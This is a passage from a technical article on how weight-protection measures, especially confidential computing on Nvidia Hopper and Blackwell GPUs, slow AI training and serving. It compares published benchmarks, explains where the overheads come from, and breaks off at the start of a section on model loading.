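# How much security measures slow large-scale AI training and inference

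## Which protections are meant, and how is their cost measured?

Companies train and run large AI models on clusters, which are data centres where thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) work together over fast links. The most valuable thing in a cluster is usually a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which encode what it can do. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions and without paying to train it. Prompts, training data and code also need protection, and an intruder can sabotage a model by altering data.

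Protections range from encrypted disks to networks with no outside connection, and many of them take time that would otherwise go to training or answering users. Estimates of the slowdown vary widely. For confidential computing alone, which encrypts data while a machine is working on it, published figures range from under 1% to a forty-fold slowdown. Much of that variation comes from where in the machine researchers measured and what baseline they used.

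### The path of a block of weights

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft guideline from the US standards institute NIST, divides a cluster into four zones: storage, computing, management, and access from outside. A block of weights starts in storage, in a file that can run to terabytes, where it is protected by encryption at rest. The disk holds only scrambled data, and a separate key-management system holds the key, so a thief who takes the disk or copies the file can't use the data without also getting the key.

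To use the weights, a server reads the file into its CPU's memory and decrypts it. On an ordinary server, the host operating system and the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones) can then read the weights, and so can anyone who controls either. A confidential virtual machine prevents this by using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, with which the CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory using keys that the host never holds. This kind of isolated area is called a trusted execution environment (TEE). It is meant to protect the weights from the machine's operator, or from someone who has taken over the operator's account. The hardware also produces a signed report of the software and settings it is running, and the owner of the weights can check this report, a step called attestation, instead of relying on the operator's word.

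Another protection is the encryption of data crossing PCIe, the connection between CPU and GPU. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how this works on Nvidia's chips. The GPU cannot read the confidential virtual machine's private memory, so software in the virtual machine encrypts the data and places it in a bounce buffer, a stretch of shared memory that anyone on the host can see. The GPU fetches the data from there and decrypts it. The cipher attaches a tag to each message that exposes any alteration, and both ends keep a running count so that a repeated message fails the check. The commands that tell the GPU to start a piece of work (kernel submissions) are encrypted too. This is meant to protect against host software that reads the shared memory and against someone who attaches a bus analyser, a common piece of test equipment, to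 the connection.

The GPU protects data in its own memory by blocking outside access to a protected region rather than encrypting each byte (Yin and Wang, *The Serialized Bridge*, 2026). The memory sits in the same package as the processor, so there is no easy wire to tap between them. Nvidia also disables the debugging port and the performance counters, because an attacker could infer from the counters what the GPU is doing. Since data isn't encrypted between the processor and its memory, arithmetic on data already in the GPU runs at nearly full speed, and most of the slowdown from confidential computing comes from moving data into and out of the GPU.

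A large model does not fit on one GPU, so data also crosses NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between GPUs. Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200) do not encrypt this traffic. Instead, a single confidential virtual machine gets all eight GPUs in a server, so no other customer shares the link. Blackwell GPUs (the B200 and B300) encrypt the traffic, which also protects against an attacker who taps the link.

Data moves between servers through network cards, usually by RDMA, which transfers it directly between the two machines' memories and bypasses their CPUs. Encryption in transit protects the data against wiretaps and against an impostor between sender and receiver. Guo and Tomlinson list both as threats to companies that train one model across several sites. The receiving server needs the same protections as the sending server, and the sender can verify them through attestation.

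The last protections restrict outbound network traffic. A cluster that serves customers needs an outside connection, and a thief needs one to copy out the weights. A cap on outbound bandwidth makes it slow to copy terabytes of weights, while an isolated network removes the route altogether. Both also work against an insider with valid credentials, against whom encryption does little because the system decrypts the data on request.

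Encryption also does not help once hostile code runs inside the protected area. Sandboxes limit what a program can reach, whether it comes from another customer or from an AI agent that writes and runs its own code. An attacker inside a sandbox tries to break out to the host. Memory-safe software prevents reads and writes outside the memory that a program was given, a class of bugs that attackers use to take over programs.

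Even the full set of protections has limits. Nvidia says its confidential mode does not defend against sophisticated physical attacks or denial of service. The benchmarks measure only how much the protections slow computation, not whether they work.

### RAND's five security levels

The protections a cluster needs depend on which attackers it must keep out. The usual scale, with security levels from SL1 to SL5, comes from a 2024 report on securing model weights by the research organisation RAND, which drew on interviews with 32 experts. A system at SL1 can likely stop amateurs, and one at SL2 can likely stop professionals who attack opportunistically and with moderate effort. SL3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 most standard operations by leading state-backed groups, and SL5 most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Each level adds to the protections of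 the one below. SL1 includes best-effort encryption of stored weights, and SL2 adds encryption in transit. SL4 adds confidential computing and hardware-enforced limits on output rate, and SL5 adds a completely isolated network for stored weights. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and that confidential computing was not yet ready for production, though its experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the strategic next step. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) has since adapted the scale to research know-how, where the central measure is to restrict who knows what, which slows researchers more than it slows GPUs.

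### What the cluster is doing

The same protection can barely slow one job and severely slow another. In a training step, the GPUs process a batch of examples, work out how each weight should change (the gradients) and update the weights. Serving a model has two phases. Prefill reads the whole prompt at once and fills the KV cache, which stores intermediate results so they don't have to be recomputed. Decode then produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A decode step often takes only tens of milliseconds, so a small fixed delay adds a far larger fraction to its time than to that of a long training step.

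Engineers spread a model over GPUs in several ways, often combined:

- Data parallelism gives each GPU a full copy of the model and its own share of the inputs. In training, the GPUs must then add up their gradients at every step.
- Tensor parallelism splits each layer across GPUs, which have to combine their partial results layer by layer.
- Expert parallelism suits mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few specialised sub-networks. Different GPUs hold different experts, and tokens travel to the GPU that holds theirs.
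- Pipeline parallelism places successive groups of layers on different GPUs, each of which passes its results to the next.

Collective operations are data exchanges among many GPUs. The most common is the all-reduce, which sums values across all GPUs and gives each of them the total. In the usual ring version, every GPU passes pieces of its data to its neighbour, first to build up the sums and then to distribute them. With encryption on, every transfer must be encrypted and decrypted, so how much the encrypted links slow the work depends largely on the choice of parallelism.

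### Four measures and one conversion

Throughput is output per unit of time, for instance tokens per second across all users. Time to first token is the wait between a request and the start of the answer, and most of it is spent on prefill. Time per output token is the average gap between later tokens, which depends mostly on decode. The usual measure for training is time per step. A protection can affect some of these measures more than others. For example, one that slows the reloading of cached data can greatly lengthen time to first token while hardly changing total throughput.

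Authors also express losses in two different ways. Throughput loss is the share of output that disappears: 1 minus secured throughput divided by unsecured throughput. The slowdown factor is time with the protection divided by time without it. For a fixed amount of work:

slowdown factor = 1 / (1 − throughput loss)

A 10% loss of throughput is a slowdown by a factor of 1.11, a 50% loss is a factor of 2, and a 97.5% loss is a factor of 40. An "overhead" of 50% can mean either that half the output is lost (a factor of 2) or that the work takes 50% longer (a factor of 1.5, or a throughput loss of 33%). The difference matters little when the numbers are small. For example, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a 13% cost for a training step that takes 1.13 times as long, which is a throughput loss of just under 12%.

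### Where the added time comes from

Asad and Grunseid separate two kinds of cost, and their split works as a general rule for encrypted hardware:

added time = exposed transfer time × (slowdown factor of those transfers − 1) + number of operations × fixed cost per operation

Time spent moving data is "exposed" when it doesn't overlap with computation. If a GPU can calculate while data moves, slower movement adds no delay unless it takes longer than the calculation. The fixed delay occurs each time the CPU submits work or starts a copy, however little data is involved.

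In an invented example, a decode step takes 20 milliseconds, of which 4 are exposed traffic between GPUs. Encryption makes that traffic take 1.15 times as long, which adds 0.6 milliseconds. The step also contains 100 kernel submissions, and each now takes 10 microseconds longer, which adds 1 millisecond. The step now takes 21.6 milliseconds, a slowdown factor of 1.08 and a throughput loss of 7.4%.

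Small changes to the set-up change that figure considerably. If the system serves twice as many users at once, so that computation and traffic both double, the loss falls to 5.2% because the same 100 submissions are spread over a longer step. If the 100 operations are recorded as a CUDA graph, which the CPU launches with a single command, the original step loses only about 3%. If a faster GPU cuts computation from 16 milliseconds to 8 and nothing else changes, the added 1.6 milliseconds come on top of a 12-millisecond step and the loss rises to 11.8%. Yin and Wang found this pattern on real hardware, where the relative penalty was larger on the faster of two Blackwell machines.

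The rule is easy to misapply because a protection can change what is exposed. Suppose the original step also includes a 3-millisecond copy that runs in the background without lengthening the step. If confidential mode forces the CPU to wait for the copy, the step takes 3 milliseconds longer, even if the copy itself is no slower than before. That is more than the other two delays combined. Yin and Wang, as well as Asad and Grunseid, attribute much of the performance loss in untuned serving software to this kind of lost overlap.

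### What makes a comparison fair

A clean measurement changes only the protection. Asad and Grunseid ran each pair of tests on one host with the same GPUs, disks and model files, and switched only the GPU's confidential mode and the type of virtual machine. They also rebooted between runs, because earlier programs can leave a confidential GPU slow. One early run without a reboot showed a 16% loss on a workload whose real loss was 2%. Confidential mode restricts ordinary GPU timers to prevent timing attacks, so they relied on wall-clock throughput and a GPU clock that still works in that mode.

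Repetition matters most when the effect is small, because a single run can be good evidence for a performance loss of a quarter but is poor evidence for a loss of 1%. Most of the figures in Asad and Grunseid's survey of serving loads come from single runs, with noise of about two percentage points either way. In a few of these runs the protected machine was slightly faster, which can only be chance. For their main result, they took the median of five runs with protection and five without. Yin and Wang had their B300 server for a limited time and report mostly single runs.

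Throughput comparisons also need a heavy enough load. If requests arrive more slowly than either machine can handle them, both machines complete every request and their throughput is the same, even if one is much slower. A near-zero loss on a lightly loaded server is therefore weak evidence about its capacity.

The measured cost also depends on the baseline. *Benchmarking Crimes (2018)*, a critique of how security researchers measure performance, sets the standard as the original system with default settings and no defences. Including part of the defence in the baseline hides part of the cost. For example, *EnclaveX (2026)* reports that its attestation layer adds no overhead to serving a language model, compared with a virtual machine and GPU already in confidential mode. That comparison is fair for the extra layer, but the full cost of confidentiality has to be measured against an unprotected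 machine, which the paper tests separately.

Tuning can mislead in the same way. In one of Yin and Wang's tests, a protected server produced 4,104 tokens per second after a change to how it schedules work. An unprotected server produced 4,153 with the same change and 4,522 with its normal settings, because the change itself slows the server. The loss is therefore 1% against the first figure and 9% against the second. The 1% measures the slowdown from encryption under that particular schedule. The 9% is more useful here because it is what an operator would lose by switching protection on. The opposite mistake is to compare untuned protected software with a tuned baseline and attribute the whole difference to the hardware.

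Three sets of measurements carry much of the evidence on confidential GPUs:

| Source | Hardware | Software | Unprotected baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and Wang | B300 and RTX Pro 6000 (Blackwell), with a check on an H200 | vLLM | Same test programs, confidential mode off |
| Asad and Grunseid | One server with eight B200s | SGLang 0.5.13, vLLM 0.21 and 0.22, Megatron-core 0.19 | Same server and disks, confidential mode off |
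| Lee and colleagues | Up to eight GPUs with emulated encryption, checked against one real confidential H100 | PyTorch, CUDA 12.4 | Same training without encryption |

These measurements come from companies with a commercial interest in confidential computing. Nvidia sells the chips, Yin and Wang work at Phala, and Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai. All three companies gain if customers believe that the slowdown is small. Phala and Confidential.ai may also gain from showing a large slowdown that their own tuning then removes, so their "before" figures deserve as much scrutiny as their "after" figures. However, both firms' papers give configurations in enough detail for others to try to repeat the tests.

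University groups do not sell the product, but their measurements are not necessarily better. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) at the University of Southern California could not get an Nvidia driver for confidential training on several GPUs. For *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, they instead wrote their own encryption routines and ran them on the GPUs. On a single GPU, their version came within 16% of the real system's running time for image models and within about 1% on average for language models. That check covered traffic between CPU and GPU but could not test the encrypted link between GPUs, where their largest slowdowns arise and where Nvidia's own hardware may be much faster.

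## How much does a confidential GPU slow a model that runs on one GPU?

In most published measurements of a language model on a single GPU, confidential mode reduces throughput by 1% to 40%. The loss depends mainly on how often the serving software leaves the GPU idle while data crosses the encrypted path between the CPU and the GPU. Software changes can remove most of this idle time, although the teams that measured it disagree about its cause.

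### What confidential mode changes

Yin and Wang timed large matrix multiplications, which make up most of a language model's work, on a B300 GPU. The GPU reached 1,574 trillion operations per second with confidential mode off and 1,570 trillion with it on. A chain of 96,000 multiplications, launched as a single CUDA graph, took 7.03 seconds with the mode off and 7.04 with it on. The speeds nearly match because the GPU isolates its memory instead of encrypting it. However, a test of raw access to that memory ran 9% slower with the mode on, and Yin and Wang don't explain why.

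Copies between CPU and GPU slow down much more. Normally the GPU reads and writes the CPU's memory directly, but in confidential mode everything passes through the bounce buffer, about half a megabyte at a time. The CPU does its share of the encryption in software, and Asad and Grunseid found that only about one core per GPU works on it at any moment, however many threads the program uses. On the B300, the sustained transfer rate fell from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second. The lower rate matters most when a server loads a model or brings cached data back to the GPU. Ordinary decoding moves only a few kilobytes per token, so the fixed delay of each copy matters more than the rate.

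Commands also take an encrypted path, and each kernel submission goes to a small controller on the GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per submission without protection and 15.7 with it, a difference of about 12 microseconds. Waiting for the GPU to finish took equally long in both modes. They treat 12 microseconds as a minimum, because a submission took about 31 microseconds when the virtual machine held eight GPUs. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) reports a rise from 7.4 to 26 microseconds on a B300. Verma and Drean work at Tinfoil, which serves models on confidential GPUs and so has much the same commercial interest as Phala and Confidential.ai.

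Confidential mode also prevents background copying. Programs written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, usually request a copy and continue with other work while it happens. In confidential mode, the same request blocks the CPU thread that made it until the transfer finishes, and the program gets no warning. Copies also stop overlapping with one another. Yin and Wang sent 32-byte results to the CPU through one queue and then through sixteen queues at once. Using sixteen queues cut the average time per copy from 17 to 13 microseconds with confidential mode off, but the average stayed at about 40 microseconds with it on.

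In each decode step, the CPU prepares the inputs and submits the work, the GPU computes the next token for each user, and a copy of a few hundred bytes sends those tokens to the CPU. The CPU then checks whether any answer is complete and sets up the next step. Fast serving software normally prepares and submits the next step without waiting for the copy, while the GPU is still busy with the current one. In confidential mode, the scheduler, the part of the program that decides what runs next, can't submit anything until the copy finishes, so the GPU completes its step and sits idle. The slowdown comes from this idle time rather than from encryption, which takes almost no time for a few hundred bytes.

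### Small losses on Hopper, with exceptions

Early studies of Hopper, Nvidia's first generation of confidential GPUs, found small losses of speed. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) ran three models on vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, and reported a loss below 7% for most queries. With one request at a time, Llama 3.1 8B (a model with 8 billion parameters) lost 6.9% on an H100 and 8.8% on an H200. A 70B model lost nothing measurable on the H100 and 2.3% on the H200. Several of the researchers worked at Phala.

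Their figures also fit a fixed delay per token. On the H100, the 8B model took 7.55 milliseconds per token without protection and 8.11 with it, a difference of 0.56. A 14B model took about twice as long per token, but the difference rose only to 0.69. The 70B model showed almost no slowdown, but it ran in a compressed form that produced only 2.5 tokens per second, or one every 400 milliseconds, so a delay of half a millisecond would barely affect its speed. A faster version of the same model would probably show a larger percentage slowdown.

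Chrapek, Copik and colleagues found similar losses in *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), using a newer vLLM on an H100. Llama 2 7B lost 4.4% to 7.5%, and the loss shrank as they served more requests together or lengthened the prompts. They rented two different types of machine from Microsoft's Azure cloud, one confidential and one not, so their figures may also reflect other differences between the machines.

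*Mind the Trust Gap*, by Biderman, Narayan and Ré, found that model size made a much larger difference. On a confidential H100, a 3B model handled 22% fewer queries per second, averaged over several batch sizes, while a 32B model handled 0.3% fewer. The paper attributes the slowdown to frequent kernel submissions and to transfers between CPU and GPU. A fixed delay doesn't explain all of the data, because the overhead rose again at batch sizes of 32 and above, where each step involves more computing and the delay should have been a smaller share of the total time.

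Confidential computing on Hopper can slow a model by much more than a few percent. *EnclaveX* reports tests of an 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B on an H200 with TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's own serving software. Confidential mode added an overhead of 35% to 63% in throughput and 35% to 74% in the gap between tokens. The two ranges start at nearly the same number, which suggests that "overhead" means extra time here, because a 35% loss of throughput would lengthen the gap by 54%. On that reading, the throughput loss is 26% to 39%. The server was a pre-production system, and nobody has traced the cause. One possibility is a fixed delay in each decode step, which would take up a large share of the step because small 8-bit models have very short decode steps on a fast GPU.

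The choice of serving software can matter just as much. *An Empirical Study of LLM Serving in Confidential GPUs* (Park and Thans, 2026), by university researchers who don't sell the technology, compared vLLM with SGLang, another open-source serving program, on machines with AMD and Intel processors. vLLM lost 1% to 13% of its throughput depending on the model, while SGLang lost 3% to 66% and often more than 20%. When requests arrived over time and had to queue, the percentage increase in total response time was often twice the percentage loss in throughput, because a server with less capacity builds up a longer queue. A throughput test can therefore understate the delay users notice. Another benchmark, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), found a fairly stable throughput gap across loads, but the larger of its two models could reach its limit with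 fewer simultaneous requests when protection was on.

### Unpatched and patched software on Blackwell

Asad and Grunseid wrote a small test program that imitates the decode step of a 36-layer model without serving software. When the CPU submitted each of the step's 181 kernels separately (eager mode), a step took 2.64 milliseconds without protection and 6.36 with it, a slowdown factor of 2.41. When the program recorded the whole step as one CUDA graph, the times were 2.50 and 2.59 milliseconds, a factor of 1.04. The GPU did the same arithmetic in both tests, so nearly all of the slowdown came from sending the commands. The extra time in eager mode was about 20 microseconds per submission, which supports treating 12 microseconds as a minimum.

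Real serving software usually can't record the whole step. vLLM splits its graph at every attention layer, so the CPU still has to send many commands. Asad and Grunseid tested it on one B200 with Qwen3.5 9B, serving eight requests at once. Throughput fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. Each step produces eight tokens, so the time per step rose from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds:

added time = 6.79 − 4.51 = 2.28 milliseconds ≈ 185 submissions × 12 microseconds

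The slowdown factor is 1.50, which is a throughput loss of 33%. If serving more users lengthened the unprotected step to 15 milliseconds and the number of submissions stayed the same, the loss would fall to about 13%.

Asad and Grunseid calculated the figure of 185 submissions by dividing the added time by the time per submission. They say it matches the number of pieces in vLLM's split graph, but they report no trace that counted the submissions in this run. The calculation therefore shows that submissions could account for the delay, but it doesn't rule out another cause. Later in the paper, they cite this vLLM result as an example of the slowdown caused by blocked copies.

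Their SGLang test gives clearer evidence about blocked copies. With the software as shipped, Qwen3 8B lost 34% of its throughput at 16 simultaneous requests and 39% at 64. At the higher load, the time per output token rose from 5.48 to 8.28 milliseconds, and the GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%. Its power draw fell from 687 to 543 watts because it was idle more often. Throughput fell further than power did, so each output token took about 29% more energy in this configuration, although Asad and Grunseid conclude that confidential mode doesn't raise energy use.

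Another model, Nemotron-3-Super 120B, lost far less throughput on the same hardware, 2.8% at 16 requests and 1.7% at 64. Each of its steps depends on the result of the step before, so SGLang can't prepare steps in advance even on an unprotected machine, and there was no overlap for confidential mode to remove. The added time per token hardly changed with load, at 0.33, 0.35 and 0.36 milliseconds for 16, 32 and 64 requests. Asad and Grunseid attribute this remaining delay to a copy set-up time of about 11 microseconds, but the measured delay is about 30 times as long, so there must be some other fixed delay.

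Moving the copy of finished tokens to a separate worker thread restored the lost overlap. The copy now blocks only that thread, so the scheduler can keep submitting work. On one GPU, this cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as without protection. Another patch stopped the software from requesting pinned memory, which is CPU memory locked in place so that the GPU can read it directly, because pinned memory doesn't help in a confidential virtual machine. A further patch replaced the timers that the software uses to tune itself.

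With the patches, Qwen2.5 72B showed a difference of −0.2% to +0.6% at loads from 1 to 32 requests, which is within the noise. Across ten other combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%, for prompts of 4,096 tokens with answers of 1,024. The headline figure of "under 1%" therefore holds only for some prompt and answer lengths. The earlier loss of 34% to 39% was also measured on a smaller 8B model. Each step takes longer on a 72B model, so part of the improvement may come from the overhead being a smaller share of each step. The time per token on the worker-thread test is better evidence that the patch itself works.

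Verma and Drean reached a similar result by comparing serving programs. On Blackwell, programs that Nvidia had adapted for confidential mode added as little as about 1% to the time between tokens, while unadapted vLLM added roughly 30% at high load and more at low load. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes the same worker thread and timer fix and reports throughput losses of 1% to 7.5% with patched SGLang. However, the 397B test model is too large for one GPU, so those figures also include encrypted traffic between GPUs.

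### A default setting that backfires

Yin and Wang studied vLLM on a B300 and found losses of 13% to 14% for two dense models, which use all their weights for every token, and 25% to 28% for two mixture-of-experts models. To find the cause, they then tested Qwen3.6 27B with 128 simultaneous requests. Throughput fell by 26%, from 5,070 to 3,729 tokens per second, and the time per token rose from 21.5 to 30.2 milliseconds. The same model had lost only 13% in their broader set of tests. They say the results differ because the 13% averages a whole run, including its start, while the 26% covers only the period after the server had warmed up.

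In a profile of the CPU's time, small copies to the GPU from newly allocated memory accounted for 1,545 of the 1,561 milliseconds by which the run slowed. vLLM makes six of these copies in each decode step, and the profile contained 1,138 of them. One such copy took 32 microseconds without protection and 1,389 with it, 44 times as long. Other copies took at most 1.2 times as long with protection.

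Rewriting these copies barely helped. Combining some of them saved 1 millisecond per token. Reusing memory instead of allocating it each time made the server 0.7 milliseconds slower, and a more thorough rewrite with permanent buffers saved only half a millisecond. Throughout, the time per token stayed at about 30 to 31 milliseconds.

The time fell only after they turned off vLLM's asynchronous scheduling. With this default setting, vLLM prepares one step while the previous step's results are still being copied to the CPU. Without protection, this saves about 3 milliseconds per step. With protection, the copies can't overlap with other work, but vLLM still has to coordinate them, so the setting adds about 4 milliseconds per step. A single command-line option turns it off.

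That option raised the protected server's throughput from 3,550 to the 4,104 tokens per second mentioned earlier. This cut the loss, compared with an unprotected server with normal settings, from 21% to 9%.

Switching off asynchronous scheduling helped less in other tests. In a separate sweep at the same load of 128 requests, it raised throughput from 3,629 to 3,856, closing only 22% of the gap to the 4,653 reached without protection. At 512 requests it made no difference. Yin and Wang estimate that it recovered about 80% of the loss for one of the mixture-of-experts models, but they compare it with an unprotected server that also has asynchronous scheduling switched off. Compared with an unprotected server on normal settings, the loss fell only from 25% to 19%.

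A worker thread did better under heavy load. Yin and Wang changed about 30 lines of vLLM so that this thread waits for the results, much as in the SGLang patch. At 512 requests, protected throughput rose from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, compared with 6,020 on an unprotected server. The change closed about half of the gap and left a loss of 8%. Yin and Wang describe this as recovering up to 92% of the gap, but 92% is the ratio of protected to unprotected speed. At 128 requests, the remaining loss was 15%. They ran this sweep only once, which they note as a limitation. The same idea on an H200 raised protected throughput by 6% to 7%.

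### Do submissions or small copies cause the loss?

Asad and Grunseid attribute the slowdown in vLLM to the number of kernel submissions, while Yin and Wang attribute it to small copies and the scheduling around them. If submissions are the cause, developers should record more of each step in CUDA graphs. If the CPU is waiting for copies, better graphs won't help much and the scheduler has to change.

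There is strong evidence that submissions are slow. Asad and Grunseid measured the delay directly, and it almost vanished when they recorded the whole step as one graph. In their vLLM test, the loss was 48% in eager mode and 33% with graphs. Verma and Drean also found that eager mode added 25 to 35 percentage points to vLLM's decode overhead. Nvidia engineers write that the two main factors in serving are submission delay and the lower transfer rate from CPU to GPU, and that submission delay is often the larger.

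Yin and Wang nevertheless rule out submissions as the cause of the slowdown in their own workload. They report that eager mode slowed the protected and unprotected machines equally, but they give no figures for that test, and the result conflicts with those of the other two teams. They also cite their chain of 96,000 multiplications, but the CPU launched that chain with a single command, so the test shows that computing is fast and doesn't measure how long submissions take. In their most relevant test, vLLM recorded the full step in one graph. That should have made the server faster if submissions were the problem, but it made the server slightly slower.

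The profile also doesn't establish that small copies cause the slowdown, because a thread waiting for something else looks the same in it as a thread busy copying. Yin and Wang estimate that each crossing of the encrypted path takes roughly 330 microseconds to set up, which would explain only about a quarter of the extra time in each slow copy. Together with the failure of the rewritten copies, this suggests that much of the time was spent waiting, and that the CPU happened to be held up at those calls.

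Pinned memory could partly explain the slow copies in vLLM. Verma and Drean found that transfers from pinned memory, which are normally faster than transfers from ordinary memory, kept only about 20% of their speed in confidential mode and became the slower of the two. The slow copies in vLLM used pinned memory. The patch that reused the same memory for each copy also used pinned memory, so it didn't test whether ordinary memory would be faster. But another group of pinned copies in the same profile took 18 microseconds in both modes, so pinned memory alone can't be the cause.

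Differences in step length could explain much of the disagreement. The CPU can send commands while the GPU is busy, so slower submission delays the GPU only if it runs out of work. In Asad and Grunseid's vLLM test, a step lasted 4.5 milliseconds. If it contained 185 submissions, the GPU had on average 24 microseconds of work for each, not much more than the 15.7 microseconds needed to send the next. The shorter pieces of work would have finished before another command arrived. In Yin and Wang's test, a step lasted more than 21 milliseconds. With the same number of submissions, the GPU would have had over 110 microseconds of work for each, enough to hide the extra delay almost completely.

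Their other results fit this explanation. Yin and Wang measured a difference of 0.36 milliseconds per token between protected and unprotected vLLM with asynchronous scheduling switched off on both machines. Asad and Grunseid measured 0.33 to 0.36 milliseconds with Nemotron, where SGLang couldn't prepare steps in advance either. Without that overlap, the remaining delay was nearly the same in both studies, even though the GPUs, models and serving programs all differed. At 12 microseconds each, only about 30 submissions would account for it.

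Lost overlap is therefore the better-supported explanation for the large losses on busy servers with default settings. Submissions clearly cause most of the loss in eager mode, and they probably matter for small models with few users. The 33% loss in the vLLM example could come from either cause. In the SGLang test, where steps were about as short, moving one blocked copy to a worker thread saved 3 milliseconds, more than the 2.28 milliseconds that Asad and Grunseid attribute to submissions in vLLM. Rerunning the vLLM test with a worker thread and counting the submissions directly would settle the question.

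### Why the loss grows on faster GPUs

A faster GPU shortens the computing in each step but not the delay on the encrypted path, so the delay takes up a larger share of the step. On the two Blackwell machines that Yin and Wang compared, vLLM lost about 10% of its speed on an RTX Pro 6000 and about 26% on the much faster B300. The B300 needed a newer version of vLLM, so the comparison isn't fully controlled, but the size of the difference is plausible. The delay on the B300 was 8.7 milliseconds per token. For the same delay to slow the RTX Pro 6000 by only 10%, a step on that card would have to take about 78 milliseconds, which would make the protected B300 2.9 times as fast as the protected RTX Pro 6000. That is within the range of 1.55 to 3.80 that Yin and Wang measured across matched workloads.

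The delay can also grow from one GPU generation to the next. Verma and Drean found that confidential mode made submitting a kernel take about twice as long on Hopper and 3.5 times as long on Blackwell. They could not explain the difference, but found that most of the extra time came from preparation before the encryption. The overhead also doubled on Blackwell, but not on Hopper, when a virtual machine had more than one GPU.

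The best settings can change with a faster GPU. On an H200, Yin and Wang found that asynchronous scheduling, the default, raised throughput by 10% without protection but barely changed it with protection. On the B300, asynchronous scheduling made the protected server slower, so an operator who moves from Hopper to Blackwell and keeps the old settings may lose part of the new chip's advantage.

### Which workloads lose most

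The table gives losses relative to an unprotected server with its normal settings. The rows differ in load and request length as well as hardware, so they show the range of results but can't be used to rank the GPUs or the serving programs.

| Source | GPU and model | Software | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | H100, Llama 3.1 8B | vLLM 0.5.4 | 7%, one request at a time |
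| Chrapek and colleagues | H100, Llama 2 7B | vLLM 0.8.5 | 4% to 8% |
| *EnclaveX* | H200, Llama 3.1 8B | TensorRT-LLM 0.17 | 26% to 39%, if "overhead" means extra time |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, Qwen3 8B | SGLang 0.5.13, unpatched | 34% to 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, Qwen2.5 72B | SGLang, patched | About 0% to 1%; up to 6.5% with long prompts and answers |
| Yin and Wang | B300, Qwen3.6 27B | vLLM, default settings | 13% to 26% |
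| Yin and Wang | B300, Qwen3.6 27B | vLLM with worker thread | 8% to 15% |
| Verma and Drean | B300, Gemma 4 31B | vLLM 0.22 | 11% to 22% |

A confidential GPU usually slows small models more than large ones. On a single H200, Verma and Drean measured a slowdown of 8% for an 8B model and 1% for a 70B model. The slowdown is also smaller for longer requests, because each one involves more computation. On a B300, they measured 22% when prompts and answers were both 128 tokens long, and 11% with prompts of 8,192 tokens and answers of 512.

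However, long prompts are not always an advantage. Many servers use chunked prefill, which splits a long prompt into parts so that it doesn't delay other users. Park and Thans found that the splitting raises the overhead of confidential mode, because each part requires another round of encrypted communication.

Confidential mode can also slow speculative decoding much more than ordinary decoding. In speculative decoding, the server guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them together, which normally saves time but requires additional exchanges between CPU and GPU. On a single Blackwell GPU, Verma and Drean measured an overhead of 21% to 26% without speculative decoding and about 70% with it. If the 70% means extra time per token, as in their other decode figures, the throughput loss is about 41%. Speculative decoding may still be faster than ordinary decoding on the protected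 machine, but an operator would have to test that there rather than rely on results from an unprotected machine.

Memory capacity is a minor concern. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode reserves 700 megabytes of a B200's roughly 183 gigabytes of usable memory, and that the amount doesn't grow with the workload.

### Lost timers and bad tuning choices

Engineers normally find delays like these with a profiler, which records what the GPU is doing and for how long. Confidential mode turns off much of this recording to prevent timing attacks. Nsight Systems, Nvidia's profiler, still runs, but Asad and Grunseid found that it no longer records activity on the GPU. They could trace individual submissions only in a special debug mode, which slows the machine, so they left those runs out of their throughput figures.

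The causes remain in dispute partly because this information is missing. Yin and Wang inferred the set-up time from timings inside the virtual machine and could not observe the encrypted copy channels directly. An operator with a slow server has the same problem, because CPU timings show which call is waiting but often not why.

CUDA events, the usual way to time work on a GPU, also become unreliable. A program places one marker before a piece of work and another after it, then reads the time between them. In confidential mode, the measured time can even be negative.

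Bad timings can then slow the computing itself. Serving software often has several versions of the same GPU routine, and which is fastest depends on the model and the batch size. An automatic tuner times each version and keeps the fastest. If the times are wrong, it may choose a slow version, which the software then uses for every request. The operator might blame encryption for the slowdown, although the GPU could run a faster version at full speed.

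The patched software avoids this by reading a GPU clock that still works in confidential mode. Nvidia has added the change to FlashInfer, a library of GPU routines that SGLang uses. Neither Nvidia nor Asad and Grunseid report how much speed this fix recovers by itself. Park and Thans found that SGLang's combination of fixed graphs and extensive automatic tuning improved throughput on unprotected machines but reduced it in confidential mode. Faulty timings would produce that pattern, but the fixed graphs could too.

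## What does it cost to load models and move cached data through the encrypted path?

A server that loads a model, swaps models or restores a stored KV cache has to move gigabytes through the encrypted path before the GPU can start work. Confidential mode slows these transfers, but much of the delay in published tests comes from software that uses the path inefficiently.

### How fast data crosses

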